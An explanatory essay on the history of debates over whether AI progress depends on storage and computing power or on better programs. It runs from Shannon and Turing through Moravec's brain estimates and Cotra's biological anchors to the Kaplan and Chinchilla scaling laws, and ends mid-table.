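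Shannon's maze-solving mouse used about 110 relays for both memory and computing. The maze had 25 squares, and recording one of four directions for each square takes only 50 bits. The mouse found its way by trial and error, then repeated the route without mistakes. It also added newly explored squares to its memory, and when someone moved the walls, it replaced the old route with a new one. Shannon called this learning, at a very primitive level. By his definition, a machine learns if its success in some class of environments tends to improve with time, and the broader and more complex the class, the more impressive the learning.

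By that standard the mouse scores very low, because it could adapt only to mazes of one size. The Hex player could play only Hex. Each needed little hardware because its circuits suited one job, so neither is much evidence about general intelligence. In 1953 Shannon put game-playing machines that learn in a separate class, above those that follow fixed principles. He compared the subject to the weather in Mark Twain's remark, which everybody talks about but nobody does anything about.

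### Programs before capacity

In August 1955 Shannon and three other researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer study of "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), they conceded that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

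This is the plainest statement under Shannon's name against the storage-capacity view, though the four men wrote this part of the proposal together, so it may not be in his words. Maurice Wilkes, who led the computer laboratory at Cambridge, had reached a similar conclusion in the article printed just before Shannon's in 1953. He argued that existing machines already had the means to extend their own programs as they learned, but he thought it would take entirely new ideas to write a program that used those means to learn anything a teacher chose. Turing had also called the problem mainly one of programming, so the Dartmouth proposal does not show that he and Shannon disagreed on this point.

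In his research plan, included in the longer text of McCarthy and colleagues' proposal, Shannon took up two of the differences he had listed in 1953. He wanted to continue studying reliable computing with unreliable elements, and to design a series of model brains along with theoretical environments for them to adapt to. The first environments would be simple and indifferent to the machine, and later ones would gradually become harder. He contrasted this with the habit of starting from advanced human activities such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. Turing's child machine would also start small and build up through experience, but a teacher would direct that experience, while Shannon proposed to describe it mathematically.

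In the spring of 1961 MIT held a series of lectures on computers, which Greenberger (1962) published in the book now titled *Computers and the world of the future*. In one of the discussions, Shannon suggested that recognizing patterns or translating languages efficiently might require a different type of computer from any that then existed. He imagined a machine in which no single component had a simple, easily described function, and that naturally worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" instead of ten-digit numbers. He also pointed out that the nervous system seems to mix digital and analogue signals.

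Modern neural networks fit part of this description. A single weight rarely has a function that is easy to describe, and the networks are good at recognizing vague similarities. But they run as programs on digital computers, which is how Turing expected engineers to imitate differently organized machines. Shannon had said only that *efficient* recognition might need a different computer, and engineers later developed chips that carry out many of a network's multiplications at once.

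### Forecasts for 2001 and after

Shannon was optimistic about machines, but according to *The Man-Machines*, he did not expect a computer to pass Turing's test in his lifetime. In 1984 he proposed four more definite goals for computer scientists to reach by 2001: a chess program that became world champion, a poetry program with a poem accepted by the *New Yorker*, a program that proved the Riemann hypothesis, and a program that picked stocks well enough to beat the prime rate by 50 per cent. The prime rate is the interest rate American banks charge their most reliable borrowers. He called the stock-picking goal the most important.

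IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, before Shannon's date, although no program has held the human title. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November 2026, 25 years after Shannon's date. The *New Yorker* is not known to have accepted a poem submitted by a program, but acceptance depends on its editors' policy as well as the quality of the poem.

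The stock-picking goal is harder to judge. If the prime rate is 8 per cent, the program has to earn 12 per cent, which a program that bought the whole market could do in a good year. Some investment funds that let computers choose their trades have done much better for years at a time, though people designed and revised the programs. If those funds count, the goal has been met, probably before 2001.

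The four goals do not specify how the program should work, so reaching them does not show whether Shannon was right about organization. In his late interviews, he put more weight on hardware than he had in his 1953 article. He told Liversidge in 1987 that he saw no limit to what machines could do, because microchips were getting smaller and faster. He thought machines might do almost everything better than people "within a century or so".

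Two years later, in an interview in November 1989, he was more hopeful about the date. Horgan's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* quotes him as saying it was "certainly plausible" that machines would be beyond humans in a few decades, but that computers were "not up to the human level yet". Horgan explains that this meant raw information processing, which would make it the closest Shannon came to blaming a shortage of capacity. But that explanation is not part of the quotation, and Horgan goes straight on to the difficulty of reproducing human vision, which Shannon had treated in 1953 as a problem of equipment, so the remark is not enough to show that Shannon had changed his mind.

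### Where Shannon and Turing parted

Shannon and Turing agreed that machines could think, that a universal computer could in principle imitate any other computing machine, and that an intelligent machine would have to learn. By the 1950s both had also endorsed the view that writing the program was a bigger problem than building the computer.

They differed more over forecasts. Turing predicted when machines would play the imitation game well and how much storage they would have, and he defended this as a useful conjecture. Shannon thought the gap between brain and computer was too wide to extrapolate across, and when he did set goals for a particular year, he chose separate achievements instead of a single test of intelligence. He also came to doubt the imitation game as a test. In 1956, he and McCarthy objected that a machine with enough ready-made answers stored could pass it without thinking.

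Turing attributed the brain's complexity entirely to its program, while Shannon also considered the machine and suspected that some tasks would need components arranged in a new way. Since Shannon accepted universality, they disagreed about efficiency. A conventional computer can imitate a differently organized machine, but if the imitation is a thousand times slower, a reply that should take two seconds takes more than half an hour. Neither man could estimate the slowdown for a brain, because neither knew how a brain works.

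There is no sign that Turing and Shannon ever discussed storage with each other. One place to look is the long interview that Robert Price, an American engineer, recorded with Shannon in 1982. Price (1984) published extracts about the origins of information theory, the word "entropy", noise-like radio signals and Shannon's preference for problems over applications. The tapes and a full transcript are in an archive in Cambridge, catalogued as *Interview of Claude Shannon by Professor Robert Price, 1982-07-28*.

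At the 1950 London symposium, Turing remarked after Albert Uttley's talk "Information, Machines and Brains" that Shannon's theory leaves out the work of computing. Hodges, in *Conference on Information theory, 26-29 September 1950*, connects this remark with Turing's wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where an intercepted message could contain enough information to identify the key, but finding the key still took an enormous amount of work.

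Chess shows what Turing meant. The rules fit on a few pages and determine whether White can force a win from the opening position. In Shannon's theory, information measures how much a message reduces uncertainty about what is logically possible, so the answer would give no information to someone who already knew the rules. Yet Shannon estimated that working it out by brute force would take more than 10^90 years. Measuring intelligence in bits of storage likewise leaves out computing time, because two machines can hold the same information and one of them may take far too long to use it.

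Shannon's chess paper was largely about reducing the amount of computation needed, and by 1955 he was also working on how to measure it. McCarthy and colleagues included a "theory of the size of a calculation" in their list of problems for the Dartmouth workshop. Such a theory would give a way to measure how efficient a method is compared with trying every possible answer in turn. They reported that Shannon and McCarthy had each obtained some partial results.

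## The case for raw computing power, and the dates drawn from it

By the mid-1970s computers were far larger and faster than the ones Turing and Shannon had first written about, but they still could not see, converse or learn much. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford University, blamed the hardware. He calculated that the computers in the main AI laboratories were about a million times weaker than a human brain, and he thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. He began a later version of the argument, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), with the hopes that Turing and von Neumann had held thirty years before.

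Turing wanted more storage and thought computers were probably fast enough already. In Moravec's version of the storage-capacity view, a machine mainly needs more operations per second, and its memory has to grow along with them.

### A million times too weak

Moravec reasoned that if intelligence had evolved several times, it might not be so difficult to build. He pointed to octopuses, crows and mammals, which all learn quickly and solve problems, although their brains evolved largely independently. He also compared AI with the history of flight. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can improve the wing once they have flown bad ones. In the same way, researchers with fast computers could try many crude methods and keep the ones that worked.

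To compare a brain with a computer, Moravec borrowed Shannon's measure of information. A system that always does the same thing next, like a rock, does no computing by this measure. If a system can move to any of *N* equally likely states, each step is worth log₂ *N* bits, and dividing by the time *t* that a step takes gives its computing power:

computing power = log₂ *N* / *t*

Moravec assumed that a brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which can fire or not fire every thousandth of a second, which gives 40 × 10^12 bits a second. His laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, could carry out one of 2^5 instructions on one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations every millionth of a second, which gives at most 27 million bits a second. The brain's rate was therefore about a million times the computer's. Moravec also used a base-2 logarithm to measure storage, taking it of the total number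 of states a machine can reach, which is Turing's definition of storage capacity. The PDP-10's storage capacity was 9.4 million bits.

This measure is weak because it counts unpredictable changes whether or not they are useful. A box of random electrical noise would score very well. But Moravec also made a separate estimate based on vision. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10^10 simple operations a second, each applied to one point of an image, such as comparing the point with its surroundings. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to every point of a million-point image, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure by a factor of about ten because a computer need not apply every operation everywhere.

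In 1976, a million dollars would buy about a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. Moravec expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper in the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and ten times cheaper again in the five years after that. By about 1986, a million dollars would therefore buy the equivalent of a million such machines, enough for "human equivalence".

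### Fast enough already?

John McCarthy, who had written the Dartmouth proposal with Shannon and two others, now ran the AI laboratory at Stanford. He answered the essay the same month, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on a computer a billion times more powerful, and thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. He conceded that the shortest route to it might include Moravec's million-fold increase in power.

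McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own figures. Moravec had written that researchers knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but lacked the power to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false". If a PDP-10 falls short of the visual system by the amount Moravec said, it should still fully process one image in about 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. A newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he had a brute-force solution to vision, he could have demonstrated it on a single picture.

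This is a good reply to the claim that the methods already existed, but it works less well against the claim that more power would help people find them. A researcher can wait nine hours for one result, but not for each of a thousand trial versions of a program. Learning from examples would have been impractical, since a million images at nine hours each would have taken about a thousand years.

McCarthy held his position for decades. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) said that neither another thousandfold increase in computer speed nor bigger neural networks would produce human-level AI. He thought it would most likely take fundamental new ideas, so his date was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He noted that programs had some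 abilities that children do not develop until their teens but lacked some that two-year-olds have. He took this to mean that programs could do whatever their designers understood well enough to write down.

Moravec explained the same pattern differently. Seeing and moving feel easy because evolution has given people a great deal of machinery for them, while arithmetic feels hard because people have almost none for it. A computer with little power will therefore do well at arithmetic and badly at what a two-year-old does. In his 2000 essay *ripples and puddles*, he accepted that hardware might be sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. If data arrives at a megabyte a second, a computer that carries out a million instructions a second has at most one instruction for each byte, however clever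 its program.

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organizers, thought that AI lacked a way of combining methods. Minsky (1996), in *Chapter 8 "Smart Machines"*, said that computers were already powerful enough to simulate a mind, if someone could describe one clearly enough for programmers. He had learned the need to combine methods from building a robot with a camera and a hand at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One researcher wrote a program that found the edges of objects, but objects hide each other's edges, and patterns on their surfaces produce false ones. Another program used texture and shading to find surfaces, and it too worked only some of the time. A person whose first method fails usually tries another, but most programs stopped completely when they hit an error. Minsky concluded that the brain relies on hundreds of different mechanisms that evolution has patched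 together, and that looking for a few basic principles was a mistake.

Minsky had also seen a larger machine do worse. In the early 1950s he built a randomly connected network, with about four hundred valves, that learned in the way a rat learns a maze. It took longer to learn harder problems, never learned some, and sometimes did worse when it was made larger. He turned instead to writing down methods of problem-solving. His network was tiny and its learning rule was primitive, so the result is weak evidence about later networks, but it does show that extra capacity doesn't help a learning method that can't use it.

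Minsky had not changed his mind by November 2010, when he told an interviewer for NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* that true AI would not come "without a good architecture". He had heard of no machine that could answer a question that depended on knowing that a string can pull something but not push it. Language models now answer such questions easily, though nobody gave them his collection of separate methods.

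### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made a new estimate using the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and engineers had written robot-vision programs that do similar work. The human retina sends about a million signals along the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

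1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The whole brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he multiplied by that:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second

Moravec estimated the brain's memory from its synapses, the connections between neurons. He put their number at 100 trillion and assumed that each could store about one byte, which gives 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for every MIPS, a ratio that had held in computers for most of their history. At that ratio, a machine can run through its whole memory in about a second. A machine with less memory is limited to small programs, while one with more is unpleasantly slow. Moravec was pleased that the brain seemed to fit the ratio too, although he had only assumed the figure of one byte per synapse.

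The result also depends heavily on scaling by volume. Moravec gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have multiplied the retina's figure by only 1,000. That would have given 10^12 instructions a second, a hundredth of his estimate. Even his 10^14 allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one. His figure was for "very efficient programs" that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. So the calculation assumes that someone will find those programs, which is the part McCarthy thought was missing.

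Moravec's evidence that the programs would turn up came from robotics. A computer with 1 MIPS could track a white line, one with 10 could follow a patch of grey in a moving picture, and one with 100 could follow a road. Careful hand-written code worked best at 1 MIPS, but by 100 MIPS programs had so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure set them better than a programmer could. Programs that read printed text went through the same change. This makes Moravec a supporter of the weak version of the view, since he expected learning to produce the programs for the machines that engineers built.

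He also attributed AI's decades of disappointing results to a lack of computing power. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had less money per project and spread it over cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. The power available to AI programs began to double every year only after 1990. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have needed nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

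In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) wrote that Moravec's article had made him consider becoming much more hopeful about when AI would arrive, but he complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. One obvious objection is that methods improved over the same years as the machines did, so the new successes do not show how much each contributed.

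The supercomputers of 1998 already reached a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person. In his view, human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He extended the trend in prices and expected this to happen in the 2020s, with home computers reaching 100 million MIPS before 2030.

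### Deep Blue

Both sides found support in the chess match of May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The machine examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead fourteen moves on average, counting each player's moves separately. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that a year before the match he had told his students it would be many years before a computer could challenge the best players.

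Moravec used the match to check his estimate. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's special chips were doing the work of about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would make the near-equal match consistent with his estimate from the retina. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. An efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible and would have fitted a brain ten times as powerful.

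The longer history of computer chess is better evidence for raw power. By Moravec's account, programs rose from very bad to world champion in forty years with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of lines they could examine. Peterson (1997) reported experiments in which the same program played better on a faster computer. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University concluded, "Brute force is a practical way of doing things."

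But speed does not explain Deep Blue's improvement over the machine that lost to Kasparov in 1996. *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997) gives most of the credit to the chess knowledge that Deep Blue's builders had added in between. The machine's speed had only doubled. After discarding poor lines, it still had about four or five continuations to follow at each half-move, so twice the speed let it look at most half a half-move further ahead. Yet grandmasters noticed that it played quite differently, especially in how it handled different kinds of position.

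McCarthy accepted the win but did not think it supported the case for raw computing power. In his review *AI as Sport* (1997), he called it the end of a 22-year engineering effort and "a major sporting event". He thought chess could have been for AI what the fruit fly was for genetics, a simple case that reveals general mechanisms. Instead, he wrote in 2007, it was as if geneticists had organized fruit fly races and bred flies to win them. He argued that whenever a computer needs enormous amounts of computation to match a person, its designers have not understood how the person does it. His evidence was the board game Go, where players divide a position into smaller parts and analyse each one. Programs that could not do this still played very badly despite considerable effort.

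In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. It combined search and a great deal of computing power with neural networks that had learned to suggest moves and judge positions. McCarthy was right that faster search would not be enough for Go, but AlphaGo got the judgment it also needed from training rather than from anyone working out how people play.

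Deep Blue showed that very fast search combined with expert knowledge can beat the best human at a task that many people had thought required insight. Chess suits search unusually well because both players can see the whole board and a simple formula like Shannon's gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Conversation has neither advantage. Moravec estimated that without its chess chips, which were useful only for chess, Deep Blue had only about 1,000 MIPS.

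### The cost of training a brain

Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second is the speed a machine needs to behave like a brain once somebody has produced the program. He expected factories to do the training on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the ones in the robots, and then to copy the result, but he did not work out how much computation the training would take. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A machine running at Moravec's speed would need more than 6,000 years to do that many operations, and a factory computer a thousand times faster would need more than six years.

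Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, put training at the centre of her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She asked when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An anchor is a quantity from biology that suggests how much training compute this would take. She estimated that the brain does roughly 10^15 operations a second. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow up and learn a profession, and this gives the lowest anchor:

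10^15 operations a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

The highest anchor, about 10^41 operations, is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems did over the course of evolution. It would apply if researchers had to repeat evolution's whole search. Cotra gave most of the weight to three intermediate anchors. These assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and use the behaviour of existing networks to estimate how many training examples it would need. They differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback, from seconds to months or years. Another anchor bases the number of parameters on the size of the human genome.

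Cotra turned these amounts into dates by projecting three trends: hardware gets cheaper, better methods need less computation, and companies spend more on a single training run. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. One reason was that she had come to think AI that could automate AI research might be enough, even if it had not yet mastered every important job.

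The obvious objection is that the anchors span a factor of 10^17, from 10^24 to 10^41. If the computing power that a company can afford grows tenfold every three years, the lowest and highest anchors are fifty-one years apart, and the median depends largely on how much weight the forecaster gives to each anchor. Cotra's approach at least shows this uncertainty, which Moravec's single figure did not. GPT-4 has since used about twenty times the lowest anchor without transforming the world on anything like the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so that anchor was too low for the methods of 2023.

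Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the whole approach. He argued that an engineer who isn't building a brain shouldn't be expected to need the same amount of computation as a brain, or as evolution, and that the amount needed changes whenever someone finds a better method. According to *Hans Moravec*, an entry in an unofficial wiki for the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky compared Cotra's report with Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. Moravec had predicted the growth in processing power almost exactly, but human-level AI had not come with it.

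### How the forecasts have turned out

People were guessing at dates before anyone had a detailed estimate of the hardware. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, who in 1959 expected a useful artificial brain in twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. Turing's fifty years ran out in 2000 without a machine that played the imitation game as well as he had predicted. Moravec's dates and the later ones rest more directly on computing power:

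| Forecast | Expected | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Hardware equal to a brain for $1 million by about 1986 | Far too early |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI by 2010 | Processing power about right, no human-level AI |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions a second in home computers before 2030 | Speed reached by 2025, fast memory far behind |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Still open |
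| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI, median about 2050 | Median moved to about 2040 in 2022 |

Moravec's later figures show how far off his 1976 forecast was. In 1990, he wrote, 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in a cheap personal computer, so a million dollars bought about 1,000 MIPS. He had expected it to buy roughly a thousand times as much by 1986. By 1998 he also thought that matching a brain would take about a hundred times the computing power of the million machines he had asked for in 1976. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same kind of reasoning about brains and processors in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

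The hardware forecast of 1998 has done much better. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that cost about $2,000 and does about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second. These are simple multiplications and additions, so they are not quite equivalent to Moravec's instructions. But the card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of what Moravec thought a computer as fast as the brain would need. A handful of large hard disks could hold the rest, but reading through them would take about a day instead of a second. If a synapse stores about a byte, home computers now fall much further short of the brain in fast memory than in speed.

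Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would match human abilities. He pictured those abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines did master chess early, and robots are still clumsier than people. But fluent conversation, which he would have put near the top, came well before comparable skill in movement. Computers could learn conversation from the enormous amount of text people had already written, while nothing comparable existed for movement. Moravec's forecast counted only instructions per second, so it didn't account for the availability of examples.

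By late 2026 some forecasters were relying on a different kind of evidence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. Such a forecast depends on how accurately outsiders can measure the speed-up and on whether it continues, rather than on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Computing power still matters, since automated researchers need computers both to run on and for their experiments, and a shortage could slow them down however capable they are.

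## The scaling hypothesis: one learning method, made larger

Moravec expected learning to supply the programs once computers were fast enough, but he had no way to calculate how much a learning machine would improve as it grew. Researchers have since measured this for neural networks, and their measurements are the main evidence for the scaling hypothesis.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a machine learning specialist at the University of Alberta, looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". He argued that researchers build in human knowledge of a problem because their projects are short. Over a year or two a researcher's computer hardly changes, so adding such knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. But computation keeps getting exponentially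 cheaper, and over a slightly longer period a general method can use the extra power to overtake the hand-built one. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen picks out search and learning as the two methods Sutton thought benefit most.

Computer chess was one of Sutton's examples. Deep Blue used massive search to beat Kasparov in 1997, and Sutton wrote that the researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess "were not good losers". But Simon and Seirawan gave most of the credit for Deep Blue's final improvement to added chess knowledge, so the example supports his argument less clearly than he suggested. Neural networks are a better example. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) note in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the basic learning algorithms existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, when researchers had large datasets and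 graphics processors.

Sutton's lesson is about which kind of method performs best. It does not imply that any existing method will reach general intelligence, and Sutton has since criticized language models.

### What GPT-3 seemed to show

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text in material from the internet. Yet when a user typed in a few examples of a task, such as unscrambling anagrams or translating from English, GPT-3 would often complete new cases correctly. It picked up the task from the examples alone, without any change to its parameters, and nobody had designed this ability into it.

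In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen (2020) drew on GPT-3 to revive an old idea, that intelligence consists of simple units and a simple learning algorithm applied to varied experience on a very large scale. On this view, once researchers have a network design that is easy to enlarge, they need only train bigger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its data. Branwen had dismissed this idea as numerology when he first became interested in AI in 2004. He changed his mind because GPT-3 used an old and simple design, cost only about $5 million to train, and showed no sign that the gains from size were running out.

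Branwen called this the strong scaling hypothesis. He contrasted it with a view he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers would have to reinvent the brain's abilities module by module and then enlarge each module. The two views differ over how much researchers still have to invent, but both are weak versions of the storage-capacity view, because in both, intelligence requires a good learning method as well as capacity.

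Branwen argued that learning to predict text can lead to something like understanding. He traced a network's progress through training, measuring its error in bits per character. A network that guesses at random among 256 symbols has an error of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to between 3 and 4. At about 2 bits, the network's sentences begin to make sense. People guessing the next letter have an error of about 0.7 bits. In his view, the remaining gap between a good model and a person consists of everything the model still gets wrong, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. A model can remove these last errors only by learning the relevant facts and reasoning.

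A network could also memorize its text. Branwen granted that memorizing is easier at first, since tens of thousands of worked sums may fit in the space that a general procedure for addition would take. But the internet contains far more sums than that, and with enough data, the procedure takes less space than memorizing them all.

He did not find the argument conclusive. It reminded him of a magic trick, and he listed ways it could fail in practice. There might not be enough text in the world to teach the subtler lessons, the networks might need to be impossibly large, or they might keep absorbing surface facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him because it worked. He still doubted that many organizations would change their research plans, let alone start an arms race, but within a few years the largest technology companies were competing to train bigger models.

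### Measuring the effect of size

Branwen's confidence that the gains would continue came from curves that OpenAI had published four months before GPT-3. They track a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text it did not see in training. The text is divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model had given it. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. The unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits.

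Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Most were Transformers, a design from 2017 in which each layer lets a token draw on information from the tokens before it. Three formulas fitted the results:

*L* = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076, when only the number of parameters *N* limits the model

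*L* = (5.4 × 10^13 / *D*)^0.095, when only the number of training tokens *D* limits it

*L* = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050, when only training compute *C* limits it

In the last formula, *C* is in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. All three formulas are power laws, so multiplying the quantity by a given factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, whether the network started with a million or a billion. By the parameter formula, halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

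The shape of the network made surprisingly little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. These networks were all Transformers, so they had most of their organization in common, which weakens the apparent evidence against Shannon's emphasis on organization.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that enlarging the network without adding data soon stops helping. A network eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid this problem. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. This is about as close as the scaling literature has come to Turing's emphasis on storage.

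Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formulas could not hold forever. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring its loss to zero. And because they added so little data as compute grew, the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The two predictions met at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 10^4 petaflop/s-days, at a loss of about 1.7. They thought these estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-4 later used more than twenty times that much compute, but by then developers had changed how they divided it between parameters and data.

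### Chinchilla, a smaller model with more to read

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found instead that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement with OpenAI's earlier result partly to the training schedule. Engineers gradually shrink the adjustments made to a network during a training run, and the run does best if the adjustments reach their smallest size at the end. The OpenAI team had used the same schedule for every run and taken some results from partway through. That made training on less data look worse than it was, which skewed the comparison between size and data. Most of the OpenAI networks were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

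To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues built a model called Chinchilla with about the same training compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At sixteen bits per parameter, Gopher takes up about 4.5 trillion bits and Chinchilla 1.1 trillion. Chinchilla still scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0. A few other improvements to the training method also helped Chinchilla, so model size and data don't account for the whole difference, but the result is hard to explain if Gopher's main limitation was too little memory.

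### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in one formula:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss in nats per token, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

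For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the calculation is:

406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

*L* ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 per cent. If engineers could supply unlimited parameters but no more text, the second term would vanish and the loss would fall to 1.85, with a typical probability of 16 per cent, but no further. Unlimited text with the same 70 billion parameters would bring the loss to 1.77. The loss approaches its floor of 1.69, or about 18 per cent, only if both grow. More storage alone can therefore lower the loss only so far, even with a learning method that makes good use of it.

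The same formula shows how to divide a budget. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*, and a developer with a fixed amount of compute can enlarge the model only by cutting the text. The best division is where a slight shift either way gains nothing:

α*A* / *N*^α = β*B* / *D*^β

The factor of 6 also shows how parameters differ from Turing's bits, most of which sat idle at any moment. An ordinary Transformer uses every parameter to process every token, so adding parameters increases computation as well as storage. This makes parameters more like the working parts that Shannon counted.

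The constants were slightly wrong. They implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the team's other two estimation methods agreed with that figure. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from the position and colour of each point in a published chart and refitted the formula, which gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The DeepMind team confirmed that its original fitting program had stopped too early. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13 per cent at 10^11 tokens.

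| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
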